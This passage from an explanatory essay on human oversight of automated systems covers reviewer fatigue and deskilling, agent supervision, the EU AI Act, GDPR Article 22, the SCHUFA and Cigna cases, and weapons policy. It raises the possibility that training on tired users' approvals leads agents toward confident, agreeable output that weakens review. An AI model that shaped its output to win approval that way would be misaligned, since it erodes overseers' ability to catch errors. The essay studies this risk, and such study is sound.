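Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth and searched less carefully without it. That habit would be just as bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

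Some engineers at Anthropic also fear losing technical competence and the ability to supervise Claude, according to the company's research on how AI is changing their work. One said that junior colleagues came with questions less often. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. Diario TI notes that the workforce study doesn't prove AI caused the drop, although in a company survey about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Companies that hire few beginners may later struggle to find experienced reviewers.

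Reviewers may not all need to be leading experts. In a study of about 400,000 coding-agent sessions, Anthropic found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. Success meant accomplishing what the person had set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. The gap could be larger for noticing a dangerous action, which is a different task.

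The invoice company could have each of its two clerks practice without AI by processing invoices by hand for an hour a week, which would cost $80 a week. The flagged invoices include 14 bad ones a day, so a 1-point fall in the catch rate costs about $350 over a five-day week. The practice would therefore pay for itself if it prevented a fall of about a quarter of a point. Nobody knows whether an hour is enough, but the company could find out by comparing catch rates on planted cases.

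### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" through both fatigue and loss of skill. In their view, agents need supervision while running because nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance and checking the output misses some errors. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who has her own task to finish. Having to follow the agent's plan, its tools and a fast stream of text leads to approval fatigue. Over time she also gets less practice at the work, which makes her less able to notice when something is wrong.

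They then describe a feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents using signals such as users' approvals. If tired people approve confident summaries and simple plans more readily, training could favour those features and make careful review even harder. This could happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

Some steps in the argument are more convincing than others. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker and comes partly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in an agent. Fatigue and skill loss also develop over different periods, so a break may help a clerk who is tired after two hours but won't restore knowledge she has lost over two years.

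One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise as it works. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised the agent, though nobody has measured whether the change made them safer.

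Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools help, but they reject the objection that tools will be enough. They say that no interface fixes an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of the right knowledge. They also reject the idea that training AI on people's preferences will make oversight unnecessary, since people may prefer the fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful.

They propose six groups of remedies but run no experiments. Work described in earlier sections tests some of them, or something close.

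| Remedy | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording a view before seeing the agent's answer; prompts that question an assumption | Reading arguments for both answers brought no overall gain in Recchia and colleagues' experiment |
| Decision design | Limits on the agent, batch review, automatic checks, clearer screens | Clearer screens cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55% to 24% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment |
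| Monitoring reviewers | Review times, rates of disagreement, planted errors, audits | Airports use planted images to measure screeners' detection |
| Training | Work without AI, critical reading, noticing one's own fatigue | The colonoscopy study suggests a need but tested no remedy |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Sending fewer cases to tired people helped in simulations |
| Role design | Relevant expertise, separation of duties, better incentives | Expertise predicted success in Anthropic's coding sessions |

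Clearer screens have been tested most directly here, though the volunteers saw far more malicious requests than a clerk would. The evidence shows that companies can use planted images to measure detection, but not that measuring it prevents a decline. Mitchell and colleagues present two of the monitoring methods as new. One tracks whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether the agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, which could help detect the feedback loop.

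They warn that monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on whatever is measured. If the invoice company rewarded long reviews, for example, a clerk could leave each invoice open while she read her email. Planted errors are harder to game, but the company could still misuse the results in her performance review.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, separate roles and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so they keep working when that judgement declines. But these measures still need staff. If the company's two clerks took a 10-minute break every hour, their capacity would fall from 40 reviews an hour to about 33. They could still handle 25 flags an hour, but at 37.5 the backlog would grow all day unless the company hired a third clerk.

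## When a person's involvement counts in law

The invoice company can decide how carefully its clerks review payments because it bears most of the losses. When software helps to decide whether someone gets a loan, a job or medical treatment, mistakes mainly harm the applicant or patient, so the law may require a person to take part. An organisation can try to comply with little effort by having an employee sign whatever the software produces, but her involvement is only nominal unless she can reach a different decision for a good reason.

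### Four conditions for a real decision

For their involvement to count in law, a person needs the authority to depart from the software's answer, the competence to judge the case, information about it, and time to use that information.

Suppose a bank employee approves or refuses loans. She sees only a score from 0 to 100 and has five seconds for each applicant. She has twenty years' experience and the bank lets her overrule the score, so she has competence and authority. But she can't tell apart two applicants who score 41, so she could treat them differently only by guessing. If she refuses everyone below 50, a simple program could make the same decisions.

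A reviewer needs information, time and authority, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. If a loan reviewer has only five seconds to decide, showing her the applicant's file won't help. With the file and ten minutes, she might discover that the score counts a debt the applicant has already repaid. But if she needs a manager's permission to depart from the score, she might still refuse the loan to avoid an argument.

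Even with all four, she may follow the score out of automation bias. The bank could test for this by planting applications whose files contradict their scores and counting how often she notices.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement as examples of listed areas. The bank's scoring system would probably be high-risk, while software that pays suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't.

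Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
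- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every output. A stop button, for example, suits someone on the loop. Article 14 ties the oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If harm happens within seconds and nobody can reverse it, a stop button wouldn't make oversight effective, and an approval gate may be the only measure that works.

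The second item explicitly mentions automation bias, but it only requires a provider to help overseers stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do. In the European Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters, people whom the researchers had warned about a discriminatory model followed it as often as others followed a fair one.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception could cover many of the cases where a false match does the most harm, such as those that lead to a wrongful arrest.

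It is also unclear how an authority would check whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether people press it in time requires a test with real overseers and known errors.

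### Duties of the organisation using the system

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them.

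Of the four conditions, Articles 14 and 26 explicitly cover authority, competence and much of the information an overseer needs about the system, but they don't mention time. A regulator could reasonably treat time as part of "necessary support", since training is of little use to someone with five seconds per case, but a deployer could dispute how much time is necessary.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume that is enough. A chart can show who holds the role, but not whether that person has the authority to stop the system or has ever done so.

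These duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (December 3, 2026) gives the same dates. The duties were postponed partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

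The new dates won't move automatically if the other standards are late too. But a system already in use before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore avoid these duties for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

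### Adding a person doesn't always change the rules

An organisation cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person make the final decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human overseer doesn't change. The overseer's role can still help to show that the system does only limited or preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision.

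According to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, under the draft guidelines it also matters whether decision-makers systematically rely on the system's output in practice. A recruiter who formally chooses every candidate but always takes the top five from an AI ranking would find it hard to argue that the ranking was merely preparatory. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

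A person's involvement can determine whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to a decision. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person affected has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let that person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

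The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person. If a bank employee takes a real part in every refusal, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant loses its protections. That makes sense if the employee's involvement helps the applicant more than a later appeal would. If she only confirms the score, the applicant doesn't get a considered decision and has no right to ask for one.

### When a score is itself the decision

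The Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it only supplied scores, while the banks made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

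The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the bank alone were considered to make a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to give an explanation only if its own decision was automated, and even then it might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which can explain it.

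The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. They sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. The ruling therefore didn't ban credit scores, and SCHUFA could still rely on a valid exception.

"Draws strongly" is clear enough when a low score nearly always leads to refusal, but agreement between scores and decisions doesn't by itself show how much the scores influence people. Suppose bank employees refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 95 of the same applicants without seeing the scores, the scores changed very little. If they would have refused only 50, the scores caused about half the refusals. The bank could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of cases until the employee has decided. The ruling doesn't require such a test, but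 the results would be better evidence of independent judgement than a policy stating that employees may overrule the score.

### How Britain and California define involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify.

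The British test is stricter than the word "solely" suggests, because a person's signature isn't enough to count as involvement. But organisations can now make many solely automated decisions without consent or a contract, provided that they inform people and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply after the decision and depend on people knowing about it and challenging it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

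California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more specifically. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a person in significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use such technology must comply from January 1, 2027. Among other requirements, they must tell people about it in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

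A bank employee who sees only a score would fail this test even if she had all day, because she reviews nothing else. If she had the full file but only five seconds, she couldn't plausibly review it. California's rules don't set a minimum time either, so a regulator would have to infer from the pace of work that no real review took place.

In the EU, publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), EU guidelines require the review to include at least a check of the facts, and "cursory editorial approval" or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. The exception also lapses if AI substantively changes the text after the person signs off.

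### Health insurance and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A system called PxDx compared the test or procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

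The table shows how much work 300,000 reviews would take at different speeds, assuming that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Average review | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 8 |
| 3 minutes | 15,000 hours | 47 |

The doctors could have reviewed some claims carefully and still had the same average review time, but not many. If they had spent two minutes on each of 3,000 claims, or 1% of the total, they would have had no time left for the other 297,000.

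The doctors had the competence to judge a claim and, as far as the reporting shows, the formal authority to approve it, but they lacked the time and didn't look at the information. If ProPublica's figures are right, their involvement was therefore nominal for almost all of these claims.

Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, relatively inexpensive tests. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to whether a doctor reviewed the claim. Cigna also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. A refused payment is less dangerous than a refused operation, but the patient may still have to pay the bill and may avoid the same test next time.

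The best defence of the system is that comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor. If the policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a careful doctor might reach the same result every time. Cigna could then have argued openly for automatic rejection with an easy appeal. But a doctor's signature suggests that someone has considered whether this patient needed the test, perhaps because of something in her records that the diagnosis code leaves out.

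The insurer also has less reason than the invoice company to pay for a careful review. Suppose a three-minute review costs $7.50, and 10% of the rejected claims, worth $200 each, should have been paid. If doctors caught 80% of those, each review would save patients an average of $16. The insurer decides whether to do these reviews, but each one would leave it $23.50 worse off on average, because it would pay for the review as well as the $16 it owed. This is a strong argument for a legal duty, at least when patients can't easily spot and contest mistakes.

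Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. A central issue was the insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law.

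Several states have since passed laws about who must decide whether to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, doesn't allow an AI tool to deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

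Arizona's wording fits the Cigna case best, because a 1.2-second batch rejection is hard to describe as individual review. A rule that only required a physician's decision might have led to the same signatures, since Cigna's doctors were licensed. None of the three laws sets a minimum time, so enforcement would probably depend on records of how long doctors spent and what they opened. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many American workers and are governed mainly by federal law.

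The EU AI Act might not fill the same gap, because its list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but may not cover a private insurer's tool for rejecting claims. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if the doctor's involvement were only nominal and the refusal affected the patient seriously enough.

### Human judgement in American weapons policy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person in the loop, and it permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, subject to testing and extra approval by senior officials.

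According to a 2018 US government paper, the "appropriate" level of human judgement can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the function within a weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including whether its use would comply with the law of war. In a pipeline, this resembles setting an agent's limits before a run rather than approving each action.

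The directive covers competence and information by requiring training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. These limits matter because a commander's judgement about an empty stretch of sea on Monday is of little use for a crowded harbour on Thursday.

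This approach makes sense for defences against fast missiles, when waiting for approval could lead to deaths. But the word "appropriate" leaves the department to judge its own compliance, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The department last revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still current in spring 2026. The department must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, so Congress may learn that the rules have been loosened only after it happens. Congress has also required notice of waivers.

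### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong things

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared the assumptions behind 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing errors and correcting bias. The policies can then legitimise a flawed system. If critics object that a benefits algorithm is inaccurate, an agency can answer that an official makes the final decision, without improving either the algorithm or the official's review.

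Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then review the case. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which could not simply assume that a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Green isn't arguing for removing people from decisions.

One reply is that his account of human ability is too pessimistic. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, and they had independent information and experience from before the tool existed. But this suggests that oversight works under particular conditions, which supports a narrower version of his argument. An agency could be required to show that it meets those conditions, and the bank employee who has only a score would not meet them.

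Another reply is that lawmakers can require oversight without letting it excuse a bad system. Article 14 of the AI Act particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, and having a human decision-maker doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. This avoids much of Green's objection on paper, but in practice it depends on authorities checking accuracy and oversight separately and not accepting an organisational chart as evidence of either.

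Under Green's remedy, a public review can become a formality too, and a small agency may struggle to run a good experiment. Still, the burden of proof seems to belong with the agency, because it chooses the system, has the records and can plant test cases, while an applicant sees only her own refusal.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave less weight to how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and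 left them to take over in confusion.

The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide but found no basis for charging Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation. Her failure to watch the road contributed to the crash, so her share of the blame wasn't invented to protect the company. But Uber's design and weak supervision also contributed, and the problem is that only the operator was held criminally responsible.

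The best reply to Elish is that a named person with real control may take more care, and that victims need someone who can answer for a decision. This holds only if the person has the means to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Article 26 suggests a fairer division of responsibility, because it requires the deployer to give overseers authority, training and support. If the bank gives its employee only a score and five seconds to decide, the bank should answer for the wrong refusals that result.

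A doctor who signs a batch of insurance rejections without reading the files shouldn't be blamed for every wrong refusal, because she didn't set the pace or design the system. But patients may reasonably take her signature to mean that she read the files, and she knows she didn't. She can fairly be held responsible for signing, and the insurer for building a process that required her signature but gave her no time to judge the cases.
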